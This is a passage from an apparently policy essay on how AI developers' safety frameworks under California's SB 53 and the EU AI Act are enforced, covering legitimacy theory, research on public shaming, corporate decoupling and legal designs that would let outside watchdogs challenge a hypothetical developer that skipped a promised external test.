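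The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, only about 48% of all the changes weakened a framework. That way of counting is probably too generous, because a new promise to write a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop a release.

Zhu also checked whether companies told readers what they had changed. SB 53 requires companies to justify a material modification but not to list each altered promise. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from what the company said. The share was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in the earlier group and 72% in the later one.

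Neither difference means much with so few revisions, as Zhu acknowledges. Zhu was also the only person who coded the changes. Language models did much of the first pass and all of the independent checks, and their results often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. At most, the evidence shows that SB 53 has not visibly stopped companies from weakening their frameworks or made them more open about it. A change in wording also doesn't prove a change in practice, since a company may keep running a test it no longer promises to run.

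Evidence from the EU suggests that companies notice when enforcement begins. Providers of new general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Many more did so as the year without penalties ended in August 2026, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group. The lab found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one.

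Downs and his co-authors could say that the companies acted because fines had become possible. Chayes and Chayes could answer that the companies had needed time to prepare, and that a third of the summaries were still missing on the day fines became possible. The duty is to produce a document about training data, which costs far less than a safeguard that delays a release.

No public audit has yet established whether any developer follows its whole safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no promises of internal audits in developers' frameworks. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, a developer from Abu Dhabi, went furthest by promising annual external audits and outside advice on its safeguards.

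Legislators have begun to fill this gap. Illinois will require yearly audits. In September 2026, California passed one law setting up a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An Illinois auditor will have access to records that outside critics have never seen and could report that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

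## Whether weakly enforced rules confer legitimacy

A weakly enforced AI safety law could gain legitimacy itself, or lend it to an outside critic or a developer, though the critic may lose legitimacy if the developer gains it. A city's food safety code could have similar effects. People may start to obey the code without waiting for an inspector. They may take a neighbour's complaint about a café more seriously because it is now more than her own opinion. They may also trust a café that displays a certificate, even if nobody has inspected it.

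### What makes a rule or an actor legitimate

The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a general perception that an actor's conduct is proper by the standards of its society. An actor has pragmatic legitimacy with people who benefit from it and moral legitimacy with people who think it does the right thing. It has cognitive legitimacy when people take it so much for granted that they don't think to question it. A developer whose customers like its chatbot already has pragmatic legitimacy, and a safety framework may add some moral legitimacy. Once every developer has published a framework, the frameworks may become so familiar that few people ask what is in them.

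Suchman was describing sociological legitimacy, which is a matter of belief. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane addressed normative legitimacy, or when an institution deserves that belief. They proposed that it should respect basic human rights, do better than any feasible alternative, and live up to its stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge it, and let them contest its goals.

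Buchanan and Keohane had unelected bodies such as the WTO in mind when they proposed their test of legitimacy. California's legislature gets its right to make law from elections, but SB 53 leaves much of the content to unelected companies, so the test suits that arrangement better than it suits the legislature. A company's framework falls short of the test if outsiders cannot get the evidence to check whether the company follows it, and a regulator falls short if it never enforces its rules.

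The lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that powerful states often obey rules nobody can force on them because legitimate rules have a "compliance pull". He thought the strength of this pull depends on four properties of the rule. A rule has determinacy if readers can tell what it requires, and symbolic validation if it carries signs of authority, such as a formal signing. It has coherence if it treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules, and adherence if its makers followed accepted rule-making procedures.

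SB 53 does well on adherence, since an elected legislature passed it and a governor signed it, but it is weak on determinacy. Franck contrasted "idiot rules", which anyone can apply, with "sophist rules", whose exceptions suit hard cases better but give a clever party more room to argue. xAI's limit on models that lie more than half the time was close to an idiot rule, while the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which contains the phrase "in conjunction with", is a sophist rule. Franck thought a sophist rule could still attract compliance if people trusted some body to decide what it meant in each case, but no such body has yet ruled on OpenAI's clause.

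### The critic's argument

The case for thinking that weak rules help outside critics has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A public rule replaces the critic's opinion with a shared standard.
2. The company has accepted the rule, or the law binds it.
3. The company must therefore answer the allegation on its merits.

The first premise matters because companies can easily attack a critic's motives or expertise. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project and other nonprofits and asked about their funding and any links to him. A critic who quotes a public rule gives readers something they can check themselves, regardless of who funds the critic.

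But if a rule is vague, whether someone broke it is again a matter of opinion, because each side can read the text differently. A shared standard can also narrow the argument to whether the rule was broken. Zoltán Búzás, who researches human rights, argued in 2018 that governments deflect moral criticism by pointing out that they have obeyed the law, even when the law requires less than the moral norm. A developer could similarly answer criticism of the July 2026 hack by noting that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. That defense would have been harder to make before codification.

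The second premise covers both companies that accepted a voluntary commitment and companies that did not. A critic can accuse a company of hypocrisy for breaking a commitment only if the company accepted it. Most large developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A critic therefore cannot accuse Meta of betraying the Code, although the AI Act still binds Meta.

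Whether a rule is legally binding may matter less to the public than lawyers would expect. In *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), Geoffrey Wallace described rules against torture to Americans and varied the three dimensions of legalization: how binding the rules were, how precise they were, and how far third parties enforced them. Legal commitments reduced support for torture, most of all when the pressure to use it was greatest. Whether the rule was binding made little difference to opinion, while precision and third-party enforcement mattered much more.

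If people react to AI safety rules in the same way, calling SB 53 "the law" will help a critic less than quoting a precise clause or an official finding. But most people have a view on torture before any survey begins, while few have one on misalignment safeguards, so a rule's legal status could affect opinion on safeguards more or less than opinion on torture.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. No law requires a company to reply to a critic, and it can meet the social expectation of a reply with a sentence of reassurance. OpenAI argued about its own wording in February 2026, and after that it mostly said it was confident in its compliance.

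A regulator may say nothing about an alleged violation even if the company broke the rules. During that silence, the critic can say that the question is still open, and the company can say that no authority has found anything wrong. The company will probably persuade more people, because most assume that an accused party has done nothing unlawful until an official says otherwise.

Critics can gain something from a company's answer even without a ruling. When OpenAI wrote that a model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, it gave critics a test for later models. If a future model clearly has both, the company cannot easily reinterpret the clause.

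### How criticism affects public approval

The best experimental evidence on shaming comes from climate policy. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested how Americans would react if foreign countries criticised the United States over the Paris Agreement, which has no formal sanctions. In the main experiment in autumn 2018, 2,884 adults read about a future government that joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Each participant was then randomly told that the government had passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or laws that would meet the pledge. Half the participants also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

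| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as it had pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government gained 47 points of approval for making a fifth of the promised cut, and only nine more for making the rest. Criticism erased nearly half of the 47-point gain. If other countries criticised the government only when it broke its pledge, it could gain around 30 points by moving from partial to full compliance, about three times what it would gain if nobody criticised it.

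A government could recover much of the lost approval by apologising. In a follow-up, 1,160 people read a reply in which the government said its critics were right and promised to do more, and the drop in approval shrank from 22 points to eight. Among another 1,214 people, who read a defiant reply accusing other countries of meddling, it shrank only to 16 points. Tingley and Tomz did not test how long an apology keeps working if nothing else changes.

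These results suggest that critics have the most to gain when they confront a company that has done part of what it promised. Most frontier developers are in this position: they publish frameworks and run many tests but leave gaps. Criticism of full compliance hardly affected opinion, so developers have good reason to persuade people that they have complied in full. Disputes over the wording of a rule matter for the same reason. If OpenAI had conceded that its clause required more safeguards, readers would have seen a company that kept part of its promise, whereas under OpenAI's interpretation it had kept all of it.

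The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. All participants read about the pledge, so the results cannot show how much it added to the force of the criticism. Voters also judge their own government differently from a company, though Tingley and Tomz cite separate experiments in which companies won goodwill by taking partial steps on the environment. They also cite research suggesting that NGOs can stop companies from getting the full benefit. Finally, participants were certain to hear the criticism, whereas most customers of an AI company will never hear of a watchdog's complaint.

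In a fourth experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, approval fell by 13 to 19 points, and whether the critics were American allies made no systematic difference. This suggests that a critic's identity matters less than one might expect, which is mildly encouraging for small watchdogs, although they lack the prominence of a group of foreign governments.

In other experiments, the effect varies with the question. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* found that foreign praise raised support for joining a treaty against explosive weapons, but foreign shaming did not. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found qualified support for the idea that public opinion makes democracies obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same. A developer might likewise hope for public tolerance if its rivals were skipping the same tests. Nearly all of this research is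 about the United States, as *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?* points out, so it is a poor guide to how Europeans would react to a breach of the AI Act.

### How weak rules can protect companies

The opposite argument is that a weak rule mostly gives companies a way to look responsible. It draws on a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organisations often adopt offices, plans and procedures because society expects them to, rather than because the procedures help with the work. Having the expected procedures makes it easier for an organisation to attract money, staff and trust.

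Following formal procedures can interfere with the work, so organisations often adopt them on paper and keep working as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts because both the organisation and the people who deal with it prefer to assume good faith and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. For example, a café might keep a temperature log by the fridge that staff fill in from memory at the end of each week, which is enough to satisfy anyone who asks only whether the café has a log.

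Decoupling can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer's policy team may write a framework in good faith while the product team, under pressure from a rival's release, treats it as someone else's responsibility.

Lauren Edelman's work on employment discrimination in the United States showed how the law itself can come to accept such structures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without defining exactly what employers had to do, and the agency that enforced it could not sue private employers until 1972. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that companies have the most influence over what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced.

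Judges then began to consider those structures when deciding cases. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues read 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between mentioning an employer's procedures, treating them as relevant evidence, and deferring to them, which meant inferring fair treatment without asking whether the procedures worked. Deference became more common as the procedures spread.

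In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by a supervisor, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and a companion case. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. A written policy and a complaint procedure became the usual evidence of reasonable care. A victim who distrusted the procedure, perhaps with good reason, could lose her case because she hadn't used it.

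SB 53 has all the features that worried Edelman, namely loose wording, a focus on documents and low fines. But it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a judge applying the act could not treat merely having a framework as compliance. The risk is greater in lawsuits under other laws. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless, and who knows little about machine learning, may take a long framework and a safety committee as signs of care.

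Some structures that at first exist only on paper come to have real effects over time. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, covers 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black people into management. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress did better, and training also worked better there. A safety framework may likewise begin as a gesture and later give staff an argument for delaying a release, especially if a named person is accountable for the framework.

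### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact is a useful test of whether a weak rule lets companies claim credit they have not earned. Since 2000 it has asked companies to support principles on human rights, labour and the environment, with one on corruption added in 2004. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and must then report its progress each year, but the UN does not verify the reports. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, describe a complaint system for "systematic and egregious abuses" whose cases and results do not appear on the Compact's website. The only real sanction is expulsion after years of failing to report.

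The Compact's founders intended this design. John Ruggie, who did most to shape the idea, expected companies to learn from one another and hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones. Critics called the result bluewashing, after the blue of the UN flag.

Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined. They used a research firm's ratings for investors, which count a company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses by suppliers. Companies can mostly acquire strengths cheaply, while concerns are mostly expensive to remove. To separate the effect of joining from pre-existing differences, they compared changes in members after joining with changes in other companies over the same years.

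After joining, members gained about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to the other companies. In other words, they added policies and programmes while their record on the harder problems got worse. Concerns still rose when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with companies of similar size, profit and industry. In one version of the analysis, strengths did not reliably rise.

The finding that concerns got worse is harder to interpret than the finding that they did not improve. Future members already had more concerns than other companies before they joined, which suggests that some joined in response to criticism. If they expected more bad news, their ratings would have fallen anyway. Joining a UN scheme may also invite scrutiny that reveals old problems. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found no sign that analysts scrutinised members' concerns more closely. However, with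 only 42 members, a few companies could strongly influence the results.

The study also leaves a gap in the argument that weak rules protect companies. It measured what members did and assumed that belonging improved their reputation. It did not measure whether customers, investors or officials thought better of members, and some audiences can tell a gesture that takes little effort from one that takes a lot. IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's publication, summarised research on 325 companies and more than 1,500 *Wall Street Journal* articles about them. Patents for environmental technology and executive pay tied to environmental results were strong signals of a company's quality, while environmental trademarks, which a company can get by paying a fee, were weaker.

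Outside monitoring seems to make membership of such schemes a better sign of good conduct. Berliner and Prakash cite research on Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In its early years, the programme appears to have done little to improve its members' environmental performance. After it introduced third-party monitoring in 2005, members began to pollute less than companies outside it.

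### The call for penalties in Europe

Shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Henna Virkkunen. According to Soares, they argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission was willing to penalise breaches that warranted it. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, was one of the organisations behind the letter. CERNAI, a group at the University of Pavia, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament among the signatories of what appears to be the same letter.

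Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few providers with the most capable models without waiting for a major incident, since biological risks and loss of control might give no visible warning. By October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating incidents as the first test of the rules. Touzet had hoped that enforcement would come before incidents.

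The letter's argument is about belief as well as deterrence. If the Commission never punishes a clear breach, developers and the public may conclude that the rules are optional, and a critic who cites them will sound naive. Other groups had already linked enforcement with outside participation. In a letter on the website of the digital rights group epicenter.works, NGOs asked EU governments to fund their AI authorities properly and ensure that civil society was "actively engaged and embedded" in oversight. This is close to Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that outsiders be able to contest what an institution does.

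The Commission has reasons to be careful with fines. If it imposed one on thin evidence and the Court of Justice cancelled it, the rules would lose credibility. Touzet estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and it has asked for 38 more.

A penalty can also impress one audience and alienate another. When the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. In the climate experiments, such defiance softened the effect of foreign criticism among Republicans and Independents but backfired among Democrats. A fine against an American developer might therefore strengthen the AI Act's standing in Europe while letting the developer defend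 itself at home by appealing to patriotism.

A regulator can also show that it is serious without imposing fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies could hurt more than a single fine. If Wallace's findings carry over, a published decision by a third party might matter more to the public than the size of the sanction. Even a decision clearing the company would show that somebody had examined the evidence, provided it gave reasons.

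### When each argument holds

Whether a weakly enforced rule helps the critic or the company depends largely on how clear it is and whether an authority applies it in public.

| | An authority publishes a decision | Every authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can check the breach against the text | The critic can cite an official finding, and the rule gains credibility | The critic can still persuade people, as with xAI's result on the honesty test |
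| The text needs interpretation | The side that the authority agrees with gains, and the next dispute starts from a clearer rule | The company usually gains, because it acts on its own reading and nobody overrules it |

The critic also needs an audience that can penalize the company for ignoring the allegation. Investors, business customers and legislators can do that more easily than the general public, and they are less likely to simply accept a company's statement of confidence. The evidence must also be public, and evidence about a company's internal safeguards rarely is.

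Weak rules protect companies most when people can see a safety structure but not whether it works. Judges and investors are usually in this position, and secrecy about internal testing makes it worse. The protection weakens if the law makes departing from the structure a violation, as SB 53 does, and if an independent party reports on whether the company has followed it. An audit that checks only whether the required documents exist would strengthen the protection, because the company could then show its customers an auditor's report.

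Both arguments can be right about the same rule. A journalist who knows about the February dispute may think less of OpenAI because of SB 53, while a hospital manager choosing a chatbot may be reassured that the company has a framework under Californian law. A watchdog with a small staff will reach the journalist much more easily than the hospital manager, who is more likely to hear from the company's sales team.

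## What standing outside critics would need

A company usually gains when every authority stays silent about an alleged violation, so a critic needs a way to get one to respond. Legislators could provide this in at least five ways, which an invented case helps to compare.

### An untested model

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has published a safety framework under SB 53 that promises, "Before we release a model that reaches our second danger threshold, an independent evaluator will test it for at least 14 days." On 1 March Larkfield releases a model and acknowledges that the model has reached this threshold. The system card describes the company's own tests and names no outside evaluator. A watchdog group with four employees asks who tested the model, and Larkfield replies that it is confident it complies with the law. Larkfield had cancelled the outside test to save three weeks, but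 only the evaluator and a few Larkfield employees know this.

Larkfield's promise is clear and legally binding, but the watchdog cannot enforce it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of gap in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, whose title uses the economist Amartya Sen's terms for formal institutions (niti) and what those institutions deliver to people (nyaya). Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's rules say that a state agency "shall provide notice" to people its AI may affect, but they also say that they give nobody an enforceable right.

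Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking four things about any rule: whom the problem affects, what harm the rule tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. They were studying governments' own AI systems, but the questions also apply to Larkfield. SB 53 deals reasonably well with the first two. As for the other two, the watchdog can write to the Attorney General, who can seek a fine, but the act gives nobody an express power to order the missing test. Company law has a similar gap. A public benefit corporation must balance its mission against its shareholders' interests, but only shareholders can sue if it does not, as a speaker on Lawfare pointed out about OpenAI's restructuring.

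Gaikwad and colleagues advise drafters to name who can invoke each duty. Recent laws and bills that let private people sue mostly give that right to people a product has hurt. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue, and a North Carolina bill, House Bill 934, would let victims of deepfakes sue. But Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. North Carolina's Senate Bill 735, which would make developers report safety incidents, creates no general private right of action. Both North Carolina bills have been stuck in committee since 2025. None of these measures would help the watchdog. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity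 incidents*), so legislators may have a chance to add a right for critics too.

Without such a right, a critic will most likely get a statement from the company. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in a public database. The organisation responsible made a statement in 51% of cases. Only 15% of cases led to any remedy, such as compensation, and in 4% the organisation discontinued a product or feature. The database relies mainly on press reports, so it may miss fixes that companies made quietly.

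The table shows a clause that legislators could add to SB 53 for each design, and what the watchdog would have to show.

| Design | Possible clause | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint with a reasoned answer | "The Attorney General shall decide any complaint that cites a clause of a framework, and give the complainant written reasons within 90 days." | The promise, the release, and no published sign of an outside test |
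| Court review of inaction | "A complainant who receives no decision, or an unreasonable one, may ask a court to order a new decision." | That the Attorney General missed the deadline, ignored evidence or misread the law |
| Citizen suit | "Any person may sue a developer in breach of its framework after 60 days' notice, unless the state is diligently prosecuting the breach." | That no outside test took place and, in federal court, a personal injury |
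| Suit on the state's behalf (qui tam) | "A person with new information may sue in the state's name and keep up to 30% of the penalty." | Inside knowledge, such as the cancelled contract |
| Action by approved organisations | "An organisation that the state has approved may ask a court to order compliance without showing a loss." | Its approval, and that no outside test took place |

### Making the regulator answer

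A duty to give reasons would be the least demanding of the five. The watchdog would send in the framework and the system card, and the Attorney General would have 90 days to ask Larkfield for the evaluator's name and to reply to the watchdog. The watchdog would get only an explanation, not an order to run the test. But if the Attorney General wrote that Larkfield had produced no test report, customers and journalists would have an official finding to act on. If he wrote that he had seen a report, the watchdog could drop the matter.

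Britain has had a similar procedure since 2002. Government-designated consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Citizens Advice made one in 2005 about payment protection insurance, which banks were selling to borrowers who often could not claim on it. Regulators later banned banks from selling it at the same time as a loan.

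The main objection to a duty to answer complaints is that it takes staff away from investigations and could warn a suspect. A statute could limit the duty to those that quote a specific clause and attach evidence. It could also let the Attorney General postpone the full answer to a stated date during an investigation.

He might still ignore the deadline, or send one line saying that he had decided not to act. American campaign finance law addresses this problem by letting complainants seek court review if the Federal Election Commission dismisses their complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days. A judge who finds the commission's conduct unlawful can give it 30 days to correct it. If the commission does not, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

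Under a rule like that, the watchdog would have to show that the Attorney General had mishandled its complaint, but not that Larkfield had skipped the test. If it won, the judge would normally send the complaint back for a new decision, perhaps a year after the model's release.

Prosecutors would object that judges were setting their priorities, and they could easily prevent review by citing their discretion over which cases to pursue. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that judges could not review a dismissal that the election commission had based partly on that kind of discretion. An AI statute would therefore have to say that discretion alone is not a sufficient reason to dismiss a case, or list the reasons that are.

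### Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

A citizen suit would let the watchdog take Larkfield to court itself. The best-known American example is section 505 of the Clean Water Act, which lets citizens ask a federal court to enforce pollution limits and impose civil penalties, payable to the US Treasury. When Congress passed the act in 1972, its members worried that the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would be unable or unwilling to sue so many polluters. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) recounts Senator Philip Hart's complaint that, in the case of Lake Superior, the authorities had strong court remedies and did not use them, while the public had none.

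Before suing, a claimant must send a notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA and wait 60 days. The wait gives the polluter time to comply and the government time to take over. In a primer for defendants, Shea and Davis (2018) describe a company that buys a factory and a few weeks later gets a notice from a group it has never heard of.

In the Larkfield case, the notice alone might prompt Larkfield to run the test, but that could also end the lawsuit. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that lie wholly in the past. If Larkfield ran the test in April, the public would get it two months late, and Larkfield would learn that it could skip tests until somebody noticed. For air pollution, Congress addressed this problem in 1990 by allowing suits over past violations if the polluter had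 repeated them. An AI statute could copy that rule, or count each day an untested model remains available as a new violation. It could also shorten the wait between notice and lawsuit for the most dangerous models, as the Clean Water Act does by letting citizens sue over some toxic discharges immediately after giving notice.

Citizens also cannot sue if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court, though they can join a case the government has brought in federal court. Laidlaw, the defendant in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and repeatedly released more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. When environmental groups gave notice in 1992, the company asked the state to sue it. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000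 just before the 60-day notice period ended. The trial judge found that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit continue.

Laidlaw also argued that the groups had no injury, because the judge had found no proof that the mercury harmed the environment. The Supreme Court replied that the relevant injury was to the groups' members. Some of them lived near the river and had stopped fishing or swimming there, and the Court considered their concern reasonable. It added that a penalty paid to the Treasury could still help them by deterring further violations.

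The decision makes standing easier for people with a connection to a particular river, but nobody has that kind of local connection to a frontier model. A hospital that uses Larkfield's model, and stops sending it patient records because nobody outside the company has tested it, would have a fair argument for standing. The watchdog's staff, who fear a disaster that would affect everyone, would still fail the federal injury test. California could avoid this problem by sending these cases to its own courts. Its Proposition 65, a toxic chemicals law that voters approved in 1986, already lets any person sue in the public interest without showing an injury.

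If the watchdog won, a judge could order the missing test and perhaps suspend the model until the evaluator had finished. The watchdog could also recover its costs. PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365* explains that under the Clean Water Act, a court can make the losing side pay reasonable fees for lawyers and experts. Without such a rule, a four-person group could hardly afford the case.

Pollution cases are easier to prove than AI cases. A factory with a discharge permit must measure what it releases and report the results, so a claimant can often prove a violation from the company's own figures. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists ease of proof among the reasons the Clean Water Act attracted so many citizen suits. Larkfield has published no comparable record of its tests.

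### How many suits, and what they achieve

Gardner followed 2,907 notices under the Clean Water Act. Claimants sued after 38% of them and won about half of those suits, counting settlements as wins. Polluters settled many of the other complaints before anyone sued. Courts rarely decide more than 20 of these cases a year, compared with hundreds of EPA criminal actions.

Most of the claimants were organised groups, and more than a third of the notices came from groups that sent at least 50 in ten years. These groups chose their cases carefully, sending more notices in areas with liberal appeals courts, and were more likely to file suit where the EPA was already imposing penalties. Indiana and Louisiana had few suits despite having some of the country's worst water pollution. The Sierra Club turned down some strong cases because they were too far from its San Francisco headquarters.

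Distance would matter less for AI because there are few frontier developers. The watchdogs' choices would matter even more, because two or three groups would decide which promises anyone enforced. They would probably prefer a famous company like OpenAI to an obscure one like Larkfield.

*Of sewage spills and citizen suits* (Green Nylen and Kiparsky, 2016) summarises a Berkeley study of Californian sewer systems from 1996 to mid-2015. Nearly all the citizen suits ended in settlements, which generally required better pipes, better management or a better response to spills. Most government actions sought only penalties. Over the last eight years of the study period, the systems that citizens had targeted reduced their spills more than the others did.

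The study could not show that the citizens caused this, because they tended to target the worst systems, which had the most room to improve, and because new state rules took effect in 2007. Gardner also cites an earlier study by Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack, which found that private suits led regulators to monitor polluters more but punish them less. If California allowed citizen suits over AI, the Attorney General might similarly leave cases like Larkfield's to the watchdogs.

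### Paying insiders

The watchdog can only infer that nobody tested the model, but the employee who cancelled the contract knows. Two common schemes pay such a person for coming forward. Under a reward programme, a regulator brings the case and gives the informant a share of the penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% when sanctions exceed $1 million. In a qui tam suit, the informant sues on the government's behalf and can usually continue if the government declines to take over. The main federal law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

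Under SB 53 neither would pay much, since 30% of the maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation. Many researchers at frontier companies earn more than that in a year, and the informant might never work in the industry again. A 30% share of a fine under the EU's AI Act would be far more tempting, but the Act offers no rewards.

A qui tam clause would not help the watchdog directly either. The False Claims Act generally blocks suits based on public information unless the claimant was its original source, and everything the watchdog knows comes from published documents. The watchdog could still help an employee find a lawyer and explain why the missing test matters.

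The usual remedy is money, so the statute would also have to authorise an order to run the test. The main objection is that payment gives insiders a reason to let a violation grow instead of raising it with their employer, and to take confidential documents with them. Reducing the reward for people who delay would help. So would keeping the case secret while the state investigates, as the False Claims Act requires for at least 60 days.

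Legislators have been wary of paying claimants. Supporters of the Clean Water Act proposed giving citizens a share of the fines, but Congress left it out. California does let workers sue over labour violations on the state's behalf and keep part of the penalties. But in 2024, after employers had complained for years about lawyers' tactics, it restricted most of these suits to workers who had suffered the violation themselves.

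### Approving organisations in advance

A state could instead choose which groups may sue. An approved organisation would not have to show an injury and could ask a judge to order Larkfield to commission the test. The EU already does this for consumer law, and the Aarhus Convention requires governments to give qualifying environmental groups access to the courts.

To win approval, a group might have to publish its accounts, show that no AI company funds it, and employ or retain someone who understands model testing. A judge could then start by assuming that the claimant is serious. For the same reason, developers might accept this design more readily than an open citizen suit.

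But the government would be choosing its own critics, or at least the critics of companies it wants to keep in the state. Officials could favour large, polite organisations, and might reject a four-person watchdog for having too few resources even though it found the breach. Fixed criteria and a right to appeal against rejection would reduce that danger. The law could also let an approved group bring a case on behalf of a smaller one.

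### The case against wider standing

Developers have good reason to fear weak lawsuits. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes how a few groups and law firms search a Californian database for factories with bad storm water results, then send template notices with 15 to 30 pages of allegations. Many companies settle because fighting the claim would cost more. Larkfield might settle with a group before an important release, even if it had done the test. Under Proposition 65, a private claimant's lawyer must certify that an expert has reviewed the evidence, and an AI law could require the same. That filters out the most baseless claims, but businesses still complain about Proposition 65 suits.

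Settlements can also serve the lawyers better than the public. In one case that National Law Review cites, an aluminium manufacturer in Los Angeles County paid about $325,000: $185,500 to the claimant's lawyers, $40,000 to the claimant for monitoring, and $100,000 to environmental projects. The company paid separately for repairs at its plant, and those repairs may have helped the river more than the $325,000 did. Settlement money for projects often goes to a foundation that has made grants to groups that bring such suits.

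The Clean Water Act deals with part of this problem by giving the federal government 45 days to review a proposed court settlement. The Justice Department has used such reviews to object to settlements. According to *How to Protect Yourself Against the “Environmental Ambulance Chaser”* (2020), a law firm's guide, the department criticised three settlements negotiated by a single firm, which had brought more than 150 cases. The firm's allegations were vague, and the settlements paid the claimants directly. But nobody reviews the confidential deals that companies make before a lawsuit begins. An AI statute could require the parties to publish those too, and forbid any settlement that left out the missing test.

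A competitor might also secretly fund the watchdog to delay Larkfield's model, though the allegation could still be true. The law could require claimants to disclose their main funders to the judge, and could bar competitors from suing. Competitors would have less to gain if the model stayed available during the test, but the public would then be using an untested model for longer.

Judges in different cities could interpret the same promise differently, for example by disagreeing about whether two contractors with a week's access count as an independent evaluator. When Congress debated the Clean Water Act, opponents said that expert agencies were better suited than courts to technical questions. A legislature could send all the AI cases to one court and invite the Attorney General to comment on what the text means. Each ruling would still settle less than a ruling in a pollution case does,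 because every developer writes its own framework.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will promise and disclose less. If anyone can sue Larkfield over the words "at least 14 days", its lawyers will want to delete those words, and SB 53 would allow it. Legislators could put the duty to commission an outside test into the statute, where Larkfield could not remove it. They could also specify that skipping a test is a violation and that honestly reporting a bad result is not. Companies might still cut whatever the statute did not require, including details that critics now find useful. Citizen suits are therefore a better way to enforce minimum statutory duties than promises that companies can withdraw.

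### What critics can find out

All five designs assume somebody can show that Larkfield skipped the test. The watchdog's only evidence is a system card that does not mention the test. A judge could order Larkfield to hand over its records during a lawsuit, but might dismiss the case before that stage if the complaint looked like guesswork.

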